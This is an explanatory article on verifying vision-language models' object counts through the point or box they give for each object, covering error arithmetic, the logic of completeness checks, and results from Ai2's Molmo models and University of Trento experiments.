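# Counting by pointing: checking a model's count through the point or box it gives for each object

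## What points and boxes can show about a count

Counting by pointing means answering a "how many" question about an image with a number and a location for each object counted. Most systems that do this are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and reply in text, sometimes with coordinates. If asked how many sheep are in an aerial photograph of a field, such a model might reply only "there are 47 sheep", or it might also give 47 points, one pair of coordinates per sheep.

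An overseer, the person or model that must decide whether to accept the count, can only trust the number or count the sheep again if the number is all they have. With the points, the overseer can check the small patch of the picture around point 12 to see whether it shows a sheep or a rock. They can do this for ten points or for all 47, or divide the points among several people. If the count turns out to be wrong, they can often find where the mistake was made.

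People counted by pointing long before models did. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on children, who count more accurately when they point at or touch each item because pointing helps them match each number word to one item. Researchers who build software to count cells and crowds have for years labelled their training images with one dot per object. Lempitsky and Zisserman wrote in *Learning To Count Objects in Images* (2010) that "dotting (pointing) is the natural way to count objects for humans", at least when there are many objects. Placing the dots therefore arguably takes an annotator no more effort than giving only the total. One crowd dataset described in *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) marks pedestrians' heads with more than a million dots across 1,535 images.

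For a long time, counting software was trained on dots marking the objects but did not output dots of its own. Lempitsky and Zisserman's program learned from dots to spread a density over the image, and the sum of the density over any region estimates the number of objects in it. For two rectangles that held 6 and 10 cells, it gave 6.52 and 9.37. Those are good estimates, but they don't show an overseer which cells were counted. Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds*, trained a network to output points, one per head. Vision-language models such as Molmo, whose developers trained it to count by pointing, now do this for whatever object the user names.

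### Points, boxes and outlines

An instance is one object of the kind being counted, and a mark is the point, box or outline that a model gives for one instance.

A point is two numbers. It takes the least effort of any mark to make, but it doesn't show the object's size, a limitation that *Revisiting Crowd Counting* (2022) notes for dot labels in general. If two sheep stand pressed together and the model puts one point on them, someone checking the count cannot tell whether the model missed one sheep or mistook the pair for a single large one.

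A box takes four numbers and encloses the object. If a model counts two sheep as one and draws a single box around both, the mistake is visible. In crowds, each box also includes parts of neighbouring objects. Two boxes that overlap heavily may be the same sheep twice or two sheep side by side, so software that deletes surplus boxes by their overlap can easily delete a correct box or keep a duplicate. Song and colleagues describe a related problem in crowd counting. The datasets had only dots, so some developers used them to estimate a box around each head. The inaccurate boxes interfered with training, and afterwards the overlap rule failed to remove false detections.

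An outline follows an object's edge pixel by pixel, so the outlines of two touching animals can meet without overlapping. It is also the most work for a person to draw. In their survey *Object Counting Across Modalities*, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) report that outlines are used where exact boundaries matter, as in blood-cell analysis. Early benchmarks for dense scenes used points because their makers could not box or outline so many objects.

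### Four outcomes and their arithmetic

To score a set of marks, a researcher compares it with a reference, usually an earlier annotation of every instance. Jia and colleagues sort the result into four outcomes, which apply to any kind of mark:

- An on-target mark matches an instance that no other mark has matched.
- A duplicate is an extra mark on an instance that already has one.
- A phantom is a mark where there is no instance. A goat marked as a sheep is a phantom, and so is a mark on bare grass.
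- An omission is an instance that has no mark.

The matching between points and objects has to be one-to-one. Song and colleagues had to address this when they trained their network. Matching each predicted point to the nearest head can put several points on one head, which makes the count too high. The count can also come out too low if each head is matched to the nearest point, because two heads can share one point.

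Matching also needs a rule for how close a model's mark must be to the reference. For points, Jia and colleagues allow half the median distance between neighbouring objects, with a minimum of 15 pixels. For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a model marks one end of a long object and the reference dot is near the middle, the gap may exceed the tolerance. The score then includes a phantom and an omission, although a person would see one correct mark. The reference can also be unreliable. Lempitsky and Zisserman tested their program on synthetic cell images largely because human experts disagreed so much about the real ones.

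Once every mark has its label, two sums follow.

mark count = on-target + duplicates + phantoms

true count = on-target + omissions

Subtracting one from the other gives the error of the total:

mark count − true count = duplicates + phantoms − omissions

The mark count is the number of points or boxes the model gives, and the stated count is the number in its answer. The two can differ, because a model can give 24 points and still answer 25.

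Because of the minus sign in the last formula, extra marks and missed objects can cancel, so a correct total proves little. Suppose a field holds 20 sheep and a model gives 20 marks. Seventeen are on-target, one is a second mark on a sheep that already has one, and two are on rocks. Three sheep have no mark. The mark count (17 + 1 + 2) and the true count (17 + 3) are both 20, so the total has zero error even though the model made six mistakes.

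Precision and recall bring the mistakes back into view. Precision is the share of marks that are on-target, here 17/20 = 0.85. Recall is the share of instances that have a mark, also 17/20 = 0.85. F1, their harmonic mean, combines them in one number:

F1 = 2 × on-target / (2 × on-target + duplicates + phantoms + omissions) = 34/40 = 0.85

Precision and recall are equal here because the total is right. Precision divides 17 by the number of marks, recall divides 17 by the true count, and those two numbers are the same. *Dense Center-Direction Regression for Object Counting and Localization with Point Supervision* (2024) reports all three measures alongside the ordinary count error, because a low count error can hide many wrong detections when false marks and missed objects cancel out.

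Suppose a more cautious model correctly marks 17 of the 20 sheep and nothing else. Its count is off by three, a larger error than that of the model that marked the rocks. But its precision is 1, its recall is 0.85 and its F1 is about 0.92, so an overseer who plans to use the marks should prefer it.

A model can reach the right count through errors that cancel. In Owusu and Sheshappanavar's constructed example, a model shown ten apples and three tomatoes misses three apples, counts the tomatoes and reports ten. Such errors also occur in practice. In *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, Li, Yang and Xu (2026) asked models to count and box symbols such as doors on floor plans and transistors in circuit diagrams. Shown a molecule with two aromatic rings, a Qwen model equipped with a zooming tool answered "two", but neither of its boxes matched a ring. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash gave the right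 number on 296 of the questions that had reference boxes, but on 135 of those its boxes overlapped the reference poorly, with an intersection over union below 0.5. That figure overstates how often errors cancelled, since a loose box around the right symbol also scores low, but the number and the boxes still can't be used interchangeably as evidence.

Checking the count in each region of an image reveals more than checking the total, but less than checking every mark. *Localization in the Crowd with Topological Constraints* (2020) divides each image into a grid, with 64 cells at the finest level, and adds up the size of the count error in each cell. An extra object counted in one cell then can't offset one missed in another, though errors within the same cell still cancel.

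### "At least" and "no more than"

Suppose the overseer checks all 47 points, finds a sheep under each, and confirms that no two points are on the same sheep. They now know that the field holds at least 47 sheep, but not whether it holds more.

The difference is one of logical form. Cohen (2004), in *More on Quantification*, a set of lecture notes on logic, writes "there are at least two cubes" as

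∃x ∃y (Cube(x) ∧ Cube(y) ∧ x ≠ y)

The formula means that there is an x and a y, both are cubes, and they are different things. Without the last condition, a single cube could be both x and y. A good mark identifies one of the things the formula requires, and the check for duplicates shows that those things are different. With 47 marks there are 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs to check, but almost all of them are easy because the two points are too far apart in the field to be on the same animal.

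"At most two" has a different logical form, which begins with "for all". Cohen imagines a barrel of blocks from which someone repeatedly draws a block and throws it back. If the barrel holds at most two cubes, then any three draws that all produce a cube must include the same cube more than once. This claim covers every block in the barrel. The Open Logic Project's *Identity*, a textbook chapter, paraphrases "at most two" as a denial that there are three or more. For a photograph of sheep, the denial covers every place where another sheep could be. A mark is evidence only about the place where it lies, so no number of marks provides evidence about the rest of the photograph.

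"Exactly two" combines the claims "at least two" and "at most two". In Cohen's wording, there are two distinct things "such that they and they alone are cubes". The marks point out the two cubes, but someone has to search everywhere else to establish that they alone are cubes. That search is an exhaustivity check, which tests whether every instance has a mark rather than whether a given mark is right.

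An overseer who has inspected every mark, including duplicates, knows the precision exactly. Recall is calculated by dividing by the true count, so it stays unknown until someone has also looked for missed objects. In the field of 20 sheep, an overseer who inspected only the marks would remove the duplicate and the two rocks and be left with 17. "At least 17" would be a true and well-supported claim, but 17 is a worse count than the model's original 20, because the overseer has corrected the errors that raised the total but not the omissions that lowered it.

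Anyone who finds a forty-eighth sheep can refute "no more than 47" by adding one more point. To confirm the claim, the overseer has to check that there are no other sheep, and people find absence harder to judge than presence. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people mostly do not perceive an absence but infer it from not having seen the thing and believing they would have seen it if it were there. In the detection experiments he reviews, people decide "absent" more slowly than "present" and with less confidence, even when they are right. The inference is easier when they know exactly where the thing would be, as with a missing J between I and K. An overseer can therefore confirm that one stall in a row is empty more quickly than that no lamb is hidden in a hillside of bracken.

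### Three kinds of overseer

How much of this an overseer can do depends on what they have in front of them.

An overseer who sees the whole image can in principle make both checks, but the search for unmarked objects is the weak point. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid up to two faint faces in each of a set of forest pictures and asked 60 lay people and a smaller group of radiologists to click on every face. Both groups found the harder face less often when the picture also held an easy one, and those who stopped looking soonest after finding the easy face missed the most. The experiment did not test people checking a marked-up photograph, which is a different task, but an overseer who has just confirmed 47 sheep in a row may also feel finished and stop looking too soon.

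Other overseers never see the whole image but can ask for crops, small pieces cut from around a mark or from a place they choose. One crop is enough to check each mark. To catch duplicates, the overseer needs to see points that lie close together in the same crop, because two crops centred on different points may show the same sheep. The exhaustivity check takes far more crops. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels divides into 300 squares of 200 by 200 pixels, and the overseer needs a few more crops for animals that the borders cut in half. This number stays the same however few sheep there are, so a field with two sheep takes two crops to check the marks and at least 300 to check that nothing is missing. An overseer who cannot look at them all can estimate the omissions from a random sample, provided that the overseer, not the model, picks the places.

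An overseer who has only the coordinates can test only whether the answer is internally consistent. They can compare the stated count with the number of marks, look for points outside the frame, and flag two points so close together that they probably mark the same sheep. Li and colleagues built similar tests into the program that trains their counting model. The corners of each box must be in the right order and inside the frame, and the number of boxes must equal the stated count. If any of these tests fails, the boxes get no reward, even if they enclose the right objects. The program then compares the boxes with a reference, which an overseer with only the coordinates doesn't have. A model that placed 47 well-spaced points on an empty field and reported 47 sheep would pass every test that overseer could run.

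## Molmo: models trained to count by pointing

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has trained its Molmo models to count by pointing since 2024. It publishes the training data and code with the models, so outsiders can look up what instructions the annotators had, how many objects the training images contained and how a list of points ends.

### The 2024 model

*Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Molmo and the data used to train it. To make the pointing data, called PixMo-Points, annotators pointed at something in an image, described it, and then, as instructed, pointed at every instance of it. The team collected 2.3 million questions with their points, on 223,000 images. Some of the questions name a thing that isn't in the image, so that the model learns to give no points in those cases.

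So the annotators themselves checked that no object was missing from the list, and the model learned from them when a list is complete. If they tended to overlook lambs behind a trough, a model that copied them well would overlook those lambs too.

To build PixMo-Count, Deitke and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector over web images and, for each image, kept the kind of object with the most confident detections. They checked 120 images by hand for each count from 2 to 10 and split these into a validation set and a test set of 540 images each. The remaining images, with counts from 0 to 10, became 36,000 training examples, with a point at the centre of each detected object. Since the test stops at ten objects, a high score on it is little evidence that a model can count 47 sheep in a field. The first Molmo was not trained on counts that high either. According to the supplement to *Molmo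 and PixMo*, the team left out every PixMo-Points example with more than 40 objects because very long lists of points caused memory errors.

The model writes its points as plain text. Two of them look like this, with the name of the object alongside:

`x1="10.0" y1="10.0" x2="20.0" y2="20.0"`

Each coordinate is a percentage of the image's width or height, and the list runs from top to bottom and left to right. The points are numbered, so the last point's number is also the total.

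To test whether pointing helped, Deitke and colleagues trained versions of the model on only the pointing and counting data, varying what each version wrote. They scored each version by the percentage of images for which it gave the correct count, on the PixMo-Count validation set and on CountBenchQA, an older and easier counting test.

| What the model writes | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|
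| The number only | 80.2 | 87.9 |
| Points, then the number | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| The number, then points | 77.6 | 81.5 |
| Points only, which a program counts | 85.4 | 88.4 |

When the model pointed before giving its count, its accuracy on PixMo-Count was 6.1 percentage points higher than when it answered directly, a difference of about 33 of the 540 images. When it gave the number first, the points came too late to help, and it did worse than with no points. Going by the last row, an overseer can ignore the stated count and have a program count the points instead, with almost no loss of accuracy.

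The model might do better only because it writes more text before it answers. Deitke and colleagues tested this by training a version on the right number of points at random positions. Its accuracy was 76.3, lower than that of the model that gave only a number. The order of the points also made a large difference. With correctly placed points in no fixed order, accuracy was 74.1, perhaps because a model that jumps around the image loses track of what it has already marked. These averages over hundreds of images don't show whether the number in any one answer comes from the points beside it. Experiments in Trento examine that question.

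The model sometimes answered counting questions without pointing, because another part of its training data contained "how many" questions with written answers and no points. To fix this, the team added an instruction such as "Answer without points" to these questions during training. For the next model, Ai2 removed counting questions from the corresponding video data.

### Molmo 2: a number for each object

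Ai2 introduced the second generation in a blog post, *Molmo 2* (December 2025), and Clark, Zhang and colleagues described it in full a month later in *Molmo2* (2026). Molmo 2 accepts several images at once, or a video. The numbers in its answers now identify objects, and an object can keep its number from one frame to the next.

In their supplement, Clark, Zhang and colleagues print a sample answer to a pointing question about several images. It ends like this:

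`5 5 758 175 6 808 183 7 852 187`

The first 5 means the fifth image. After that, the numbers come in threes: the object's number, then its distance from the left edge and from the top, in thousandths of the image's width and height. Object 5 is at (758, 175), object 6 at (808, 183) and object 7 at (852, 187). Within an image, the points are listed from left to right.

Suppose the fifth image is a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. The point for object 5 is then 3,032 pixels from the left and 525 from the top, and an overseer could cut out a crop there. The point for object 6 is about 200 pixels further right. If the objects are sheep 60 pixels long, the two points can't be on the same animal. If the sheep are 400 pixels long, they could be, and the overseer should look at both points in one crop.

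The sample answer contains six points, but the last is numbered 7 because the numbering skips from 1 to 3. This is probably a slip in the illustration, since the supplement says the numbers run in sequence from 1, and it isn't evidence of how often the model skips a number. Still, an overseer who read only the last number would record seven objects instead of six, and a program that counted the points would catch the error.

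A second sample shows how the numbering works in a video. Object 1 has a point at 0.0 seconds, objects 1 and 2 both have points at 0.5 seconds, and only object 2 has a point at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. That makes five points but two objects. The mark count for a track like this is the number of different objects, and a repeated number marks an object as the same one as half a second earlier. An overseer has to compare two frames to check that.

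When asked only how many objects there are, Molmo 2 usually has to mark each one with a single point, in one frame of the video. It was trained on the work of people who found a frame in which an object appeared and clicked on it. They answered more than 650,000 queries this way on 280,000 videos, with an average of six points per video. Duplicate points are harder to spot in a video than in a photograph. If a dog leaves the picture and returns a minute later, the model may mark it twice, in frames far apart and on opposite sides of the screen, and nothing in the coordinates would indicate that both points mark the same dog.

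In video, a model can also miss objects because it doesn't process every frame. Molmo 2 samples two frames per second, up to 384 frames in the final evaluations, which covers 192 seconds. In a longer video it spreads the 384 frames over the whole length, so a 32-minute film gets one frame every five seconds. A bird that crosses the picture between two of those frames gets no mark, however good the model is at finding birds.

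### Counting and pointing scores for video

For their main video counting test, Molmo2-VideoCount, Clark, Zhang and colleagues collected 533 questions about objects, animals and actions, with up to 60 points in an answer. The 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 gave exactly the right number for 35.5% of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model of the same size, scored 29.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5 35.8% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 37.1%. Molmo 2's count was close for 53.3% of the questions, meaning that it was off by no more than one plus 5% of the true count, rounded down (three for 47 sheep, for example).

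GPT-5 and Molmo 2 give about equally accurate totals on this test, but the locations GPT-5 gives are almost no use for checking its count. On a separate set of 181 videos, Clark, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' points with outlines of the objects. Molmo 2 had an F1 of 38.4, Gemini 3 Pro 20.0 and GPT-5 only 4.1. The researchers had tried several prompts, and both points and boxes, to get better locations from the other companies' models.

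Pointing before answering also improved video counting on one test but not on another. In smaller models that the team trained for comparison, it raised accuracy on a validation set for Molmo2-VideoCount from 28.1 to 34.5. It made no real difference on BURST-VideoCount, a test of 2,200 questions that the team derived from existing object tracks, where the figures were 61.3 and 61.5.

The team also emphasized high counts more than in 2024. They used videos with up to 60 points and showed the model examples with medium and high counts more often than these occur in the data. In the comparison models, this raised accuracy on the Molmo2-VideoCount validation set from 32.1 to 34.5, but accuracy on BURST-VideoCount dropped slightly, from 62.4 to 61.5.

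### MolmoPoint: choosing a patch

A model that writes coordinates has to learn to turn the location of the sheep it has found into digits such as 758 and 175. Clark, Yang and colleagues removed that step in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens* (March 2026). MolmoPoint chooses a piece of the image directly, in three stages.

Vision-language models cut an image into small squares and represent each one by a list of numbers. In MolmoPoint the first stage chooses a patch, a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The model computes a list of 512 numbers, *q*, that describes what it is looking for, and compares it with a similar list, *k*, for each patch:

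score of a patch = (*k* · *q*) / √512

The dot product *k* · *q* is large when the two lists match, and the model chooses the patch with the highest score. In the second stage, it chooses one of the four squares of 14 by 14 pixels inside that patch. In the third, it chooses one of nine positions in a three-by-three grid within that square, which fixes the point to within about five pixels. This takes three tokens, the units of a model's output, whereas Molmo 2 needed eight for a pair of coordinates.

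Ai2 had tried special tokens for locations in 2024, but they scored 80.9 on PixMo-Count, while plain text scored 86.3. The new tokens seem to work better because they refer to something the model has already seen in the image, so the model doesn't have to learn a coordinate system. When Clark, Yang and colleagues trained both designs on only 8,192 pointing examples, the new one scored about 20 points higher.

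#### Repeated points

MolmoPoint works through the patches in a fixed order and cannot choose one that comes before its last choice. Each patch's score also depends on its distance from the last patch chosen, which helps the model keep track of its position. The software blocks a second point in the same small square because Clark, Yang and colleagues noticed that such a point almost always marked the same object again.

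These rules don't prevent every duplicate, and they can cause omissions. A sheep 60 pixels long extends over several small squares, so it can still get two points. Two birds far from the camera that fit inside one square can't both get a point. And if the model skips a sheep, the fixed order prevents it from adding the point later. Repeated marks are also a problem for other designs, including Rex-Omni, which writes boxes for dense scenes.

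#### When to stop

The earlier models ended the list by writing its closing characters instead of another point. In the new design, once the model began a point, it had to choose a patch even if none scored well, and in videos it sometimes produced far too many points.

Clark, Yang and colleagues therefore added an option that means "no more points". It has its own list of 512 numbers, which the model learns in training, and it is scored alongside the patches. If it gets the highest score, the list of points ends.

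In smaller training runs, the stopping option reduced overcounts from 10.3% to 3.6% of video answers. An answer counted as an overcount if it had more than ten points and at least twice the correct number. In these runs, the option improved results on images only slightly, raising the F1 on PixMo-Points from 84.7 to 85.2.

The stopping option is the closest thing in the model to a check that every object has been counted. The model stops when no remaining patch scores higher than "stop", which amounts to claiming that there are no more sheep. The finished list doesn't show an overseer how close the scores were. With access to them, the overseer could in principle check the patches that came closest to getting a point first, which would be quicker than searching the whole field. This would not help with a lamb that scored low because the model mistook it for a stone.

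#### Better marks, slightly worse counts

The table compares three generations of Molmo with Gemini 3 Pro. The first three columns of scores come from PixMo-Points, where models are scored on the points they give. The last two show how often the stated count was exactly right.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | PixMo-Count | Molmo2-VideoCount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D (2024) | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 84.8 | – |
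| Molmo2-8B | 86.4 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 88.5 | 35.5 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 89.3 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 37.1 |

(The F1 can be lower than both precision and recall, presumably because each figure is an average over images.)

F1 rose from 85.2 for Molmo 2 to 89.2 for MolmoPoint. Recall rose more than precision, so much of the gain came from objects that Molmo 2 would have missed. MolmoPoint still leaves about one object in ten unmarked. People remain well ahead on Point-Bench, another pointing test, scoring 95.6 in its counting category, compared with 74.5 for MolmoPoint and 71.4 for Molmo 2.

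Accuracy on PixMo-Count nevertheless fell by 0.9 points, or about five images out of 540. Clark, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model occasionally being off by one when an image contains many objects of the same kind. In one of their examples, MolmoPoint finds a second, partly hidden saddle, and in another it misses one of several plates.

The two results are compatible because a single missed plate makes the count wrong but barely lowers the F1. A wrong count also becomes more likely as the number of objects grows. If a model finds each object with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, and never makes a false mark, it will count correctly in 82% of images with ten objects but only 39% of images with 47. Anyone checking a large count should therefore expect the total to be slightly off even when nearly every mark is correct.

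For video, the exact score hardly changed, from 35.5 for Molmo 2 to 35.6 for MolmoPoint. A version that Clark, Yang and colleagues trained only for video pointing reached 36.0 and came close more often, in 58.7% of cases against 53.3% for Molmo 2. They also compared the two models' answers to 470 video questions by eye, and MolmoPoint won 188 times, Molmo 2 won 130 times, and 152 were ties. Both judges had co-written the paper, although the interface showed the models in random order. Molmo 2 sometimes put whole lines of wrong points across several frames. These points make the count wrong, but a person who glances at the marked video would see them at once.

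### Molmo 3

Ai2 published results for Molmo 3 on 3 December 2026. Enter.co's news report, *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6*, describes a model with a new understanding of three-dimensional space, available in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given photographs of a kettle, the model can point to where a person should hold the kettle and show which way to move it. It can also tell whether an object would be hidden from another angle. In a test of distances in 3D scenes, the larger version's answers were within the allowed margin 76% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored below 60%.

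The results in Enter.co's report include no counting test. Molmo 3's average on general image understanding is almost the same as its predecessor's, and its results on long videos are slightly worse, but counting could have improved or worsened without changing the average. A better understanding of which objects hide others could help the model miss fewer objects, but these scores don't show that it does.

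### Molmo2Fish: salmon in sonar footage

Researchers count salmon in underwater sonar video to track population changes and manage fisheries. In October 2026, Ai2's *How Molmo 2's open release helped an MIT researcher rethink fish tracking* described Molmo2Fish, an experimental version of Molmo 2 for this work. Kai Van Brunt developed it as a visiting student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

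In these videos the count depends on keeping each fish's identity straight. Tracking software sometimes loses sight of a fish, confuses two fish, or switches from one to another. Suppose three salmon swim past:

- The software loses one of them for a second and then picks it up again under a new number. The count is four, because one fish has become two.
- One salmon leaves as another arrives, and the software gives both the same number. The count is two.
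- Two salmon cross and exchange numbers. The count is still three, although both tracks are wrong from that moment on.

The first two errors can also cancel if they happen in the same video. In all of these cases every point may lie on a fish, so an overseer who checked the points one at a time would find nothing wrong. Van Brunt noticed that the fish were easier to tell apart in motion than in a single frame, so even for this simpler check an overseer should ask for short clips around a point instead of still crops.

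After training on salmon videos, Molmo2Fish tracked fish about as well as a specialised fish-tracking system, though the results differed from river to river. Correcting tracks by hand can mean changing them in many frames. Van Brunt wanted researchers to be able to describe the mistake instead, so he trained the model on sets of three items: a first attempt at the tracks, an instruction for changing them, and the corrected tracks. A researcher can now tell the model that it missed a fish or treated two fish as one, and the model produces new tracks.

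To report a missed fish, the researcher still has to find it without help from the tracks. They also have to check the tracks again after the model rewrites them, because it could change one that was right.

The corrections worked especially well on tracks from a conventional system. That system and Molmo2Fish tended to make different mistakes, so Molmo2Fish could fix some of the other system's errors. It had more trouble improving its own best tracks, even when the instructions were clear. Ai2 doesn't report how much the corrections improved the fish counts, and no one has yet deployed the model on a river.

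## The Trento experiments: does the stated number come from the points?

Checking the points in an answer helps verify the stated number only if the model got the number from those points. A model could also estimate the number from the whole image and add points as illustration.

In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) at the University of Trento trained four open vision-language models to count. They then hid the image, or removed points, to find out whether the stated number depended on the image or the points.

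### Training and test images

The models were Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and InternVL3.5, with 8 billion each. Alghisi and colleagues trained each model in two ways. One version gives only the number. The other lists the objects' coordinates first, like this:

`Coordinates: (0, 3), (2, 7), (5, 1). Answer: 3`

Most of the images are computer drawings of coloured shapes on a black background. An invisible 9-by-9 grid divides each image into cells, and a point's coordinates are the row and column of its cell, numbered from 0. No cell holds more than one shape, so shapes never overlap, and a point counts as correct if it is in the right cell.

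The training images contained 1 to 9 of the objects to be counted. On new images in the same range, the pointing versions gave the right number at least 99.7% of the time. The harder test had 10 to 18 objects per image. A separate test had 1 to 9 objects but also included as many as nine distractors, such as red circles when the question was about blue stars. The researchers had trained the models for that test with up to three distractors.

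They also trained and tested the models on photographs from OCID, a dataset of household objects on tables and floors. The objects are often stacked or partly hidden. The training photographs showed up to 10 objects, and the harder test photographs showed 11 to 20.

### Counting the points instead of reading the number

The table gives the results on the 17,496 drawings with 10 to 18 objects. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of counts that were exactly right. The last shows how often the stated count equalled the mark count.

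| Model | Direct answer | Stated after pointing | Number of points | Stated count = mark count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 31.7 | 19.5 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.9 | 46.5 | 94.8 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 31.1 | 72.4 | 92.1 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.4 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 99.3 |

For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, counting the points instead of reading the stated number doubled the accuracy. For InternVL3.5, it made almost no difference, because the stated number nearly always matched the number of points the model had just listed.

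The smallest model did so for only one image in five, and its stated numbers were worse than those of the version that never pointed. Yet its points gave the right total for 82% of the images. It had never stated a number above nine in this training, which may be why its stated numbers went wrong before its points did.

When Deitke and colleagues had a program count Molmo's points, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But they only tested counts within the range Molmo had trained on. Beyond that range, the Trento results suggest that the number of points is more reliable than the stated number whenever the two disagree.

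All the figures are much lower for the photographs. With 11 to 20 objects, the number of points was right for 16.3% (LLaVA-OneVision) to 33.5% (Qwen2.5-VL 7B) of the 510 images. The stated number was right for 1.0% to 25.9%, and the direct answer for 2.2% to 18.8%.

As with MolmoPoint, one missed object is enough to make a total wrong, so these results don't mean that most of the points were wrong. Alghisi and colleagues scored the points only on the drawings, so it is unclear how many of the correct totals for photographs came from correct points.

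### How good the points were

On the harder drawings, F1 ranged from 94.5 for the smallest model to 99.9 for InternVL3.5. The share of images with every point correct was lower, at 76.1% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 80.9% for LLaVA-OneVision, 88.1% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 98.1% for InternVL3.5.

LLaVA-OneVision gave the right number of points for 92.1% of the images but a fully correct set of points for only 80.9%. So in about 11% of the images, false points and missed objects cancelled out. For the two Qwen models, this happened in about 6% or 7% of the images.

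The test with distractors shows that agreement between the stated count and the number of points is weak evidence that the points are correct. With nine distractors, the two numbers agreed for at least 98.5% of the images in every model, but Qwen2.5-VL 3B and LLaVA-OneVision gave a fully correct set of points for only about 70%. Checking for points outside the frame would not have helped much either, because at most 0.2% of the coordinates in any test fell there.

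On the harder drawings, both Qwen models and LLaVA-OneVision also had a higher F1 on the left side of the image than on the right, while InternVL3.5 was almost equally accurate everywhere. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the Qwen family, because LLaVA-OneVision uses a Qwen language model. InternVL3.5 may lack this bias because it cuts large images into tiles before processing them.

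An overseer who can check only a few crops could use such a pattern to decide where to search for missed objects first, but they would need to measure it for their own model and kind of image. With distractors, the smallest Qwen model was weakest along the bottom and right edges.

### Hiding the image and removing points

To separate the influence of the points from that of the image, Alghisi and colleagues gave each model the true coordinates with a black image. The models could then get the right number only from the coordinates, yet their accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of what it was with the real image.

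Then they restored the image and left one coordinate out of the list. A model that still used the image at this stage could detect that an object had no point. The models almost never did, and accuracy fell by 82 to 94 percentage points. Given an image of five stars and a list of four coordinates, the models presumably answered "four".

Both tests used images with 1 to 9 objects, where the stated count matched the number of marks almost every time. In that range, the stated number does come from the points. With 10 to 18 objects, InternVL3.5's stated number still followed its points, but the smaller Qwen's usually didn't. Jia and colleagues found a similar split by secretly removing or adding marks while a model was counting.

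So the stated number can come from the points even when the points are wrong. If a model leaves a lamb out of its list of points, the total will leave it out too, because the model is only counting the entries in the list. An overseer who confirms every point has confirmed everything that went into the number, but neither the overseer nor the model has searched the rest of the field for missed lambs.

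#### Replacing the coordinates with an X

To test whether a list of any kind would help, the researchers trained versions that wrote an "X" for each object instead of its coordinates. These versions still gave the right number more than 97% of the time with 1 to 9 objects, but accuracy fell by 61 to 91 percentage points with 10 to 18.

Some of these drops are larger than the accuracy of the stated numbers in the table, so they must be measured from the accuracy of counting the points. On that reading, the versions that wrote X's were right between about 3% and 37% of the time, and each did worse than the version that answered directly. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did worst, often writing X after X without giving an answer. Unlike a list of coordinates, a row of X's records only how many objects the model has counted, not which ones, which may explain why the model lost its place.

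A further experiment suggests why direct answers break down as the number of objects grows. A model processes its input in a series of layers. Alghisi and colleagues took one layer at a time and replaced the model's internal representation of an image with that of another image containing a different number of objects. The replacement changed the answer in the early layers but had no effect in the last ones. In most of the models that answered directly, it kept affecting the answer until a later layer when there were more objects to count, so a large count may need more layers than the model has. In the pointing versions, it stopped affecting the answer at about the same layer regardless of the number of objects.

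### Models without this training

An overseer might hope to make any model's count checkable by asking for points. On the drawings with 1 to 9 objects, this mostly made untrained models less accurate:

| Model, before the Trento training | Direct answer | Stated after pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 66.8 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 87.2 | 62.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
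| Molmo 7B | 53.1 | 99.95 |

Qwen2.5-VL 7B kept its accuracy, but most of its coordinates lay outside the image, so its correct numbers can't have come from correct points. Only Molmo, which Ai2 had already trained to point, gained much.

What a model learns also depends on which part of its answer the training rewards. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Object Counting in Vision-Language Models using Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Nair and Lei trained a small Qwen model by scoring its answers and reinforcing the better ones. When they rewarded only the right total, the model gave it 65.5% of the time but stopped giving points, so its score for points was zero. Rewarding only the accuracy of the points raised that score to 93.8%, but the totals were right 0.7% of the time.

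A combination of rewards, including one for stating a number that matched the number of points, brought the two scores to 68.6% and 92.2%. The test set had only 100 examples. Still, the two extreme results show that a model can learn either counting or pointing without the other.

### Where the points come from

If the number comes from the points, we also need to know what determines the points. To study this, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, measured attention in the first Molmo. Attention here means the weights that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next piece of text. While Molmo listed points, its attention moved from object to object, and in the middle layers it was centred close to the coordinates Molmo was writing.

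They then swapped the attention for one point with the attention for another. Molmo became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention helped determine the point. A point in Molmo's answer therefore records which part of the image the model was using when it wrote the point.

The swaps also caused artificial slips in the count, and their effect depended heavily on direction. If Molmo is about to mark object 3 and receives the attention for object 7, it marks object 7, goes on to object 8, and never returns to objects 3 to 6. If it is about to mark object 7 and receives the attention for object 3, it marks object 3 a second time, then continues with object 7.

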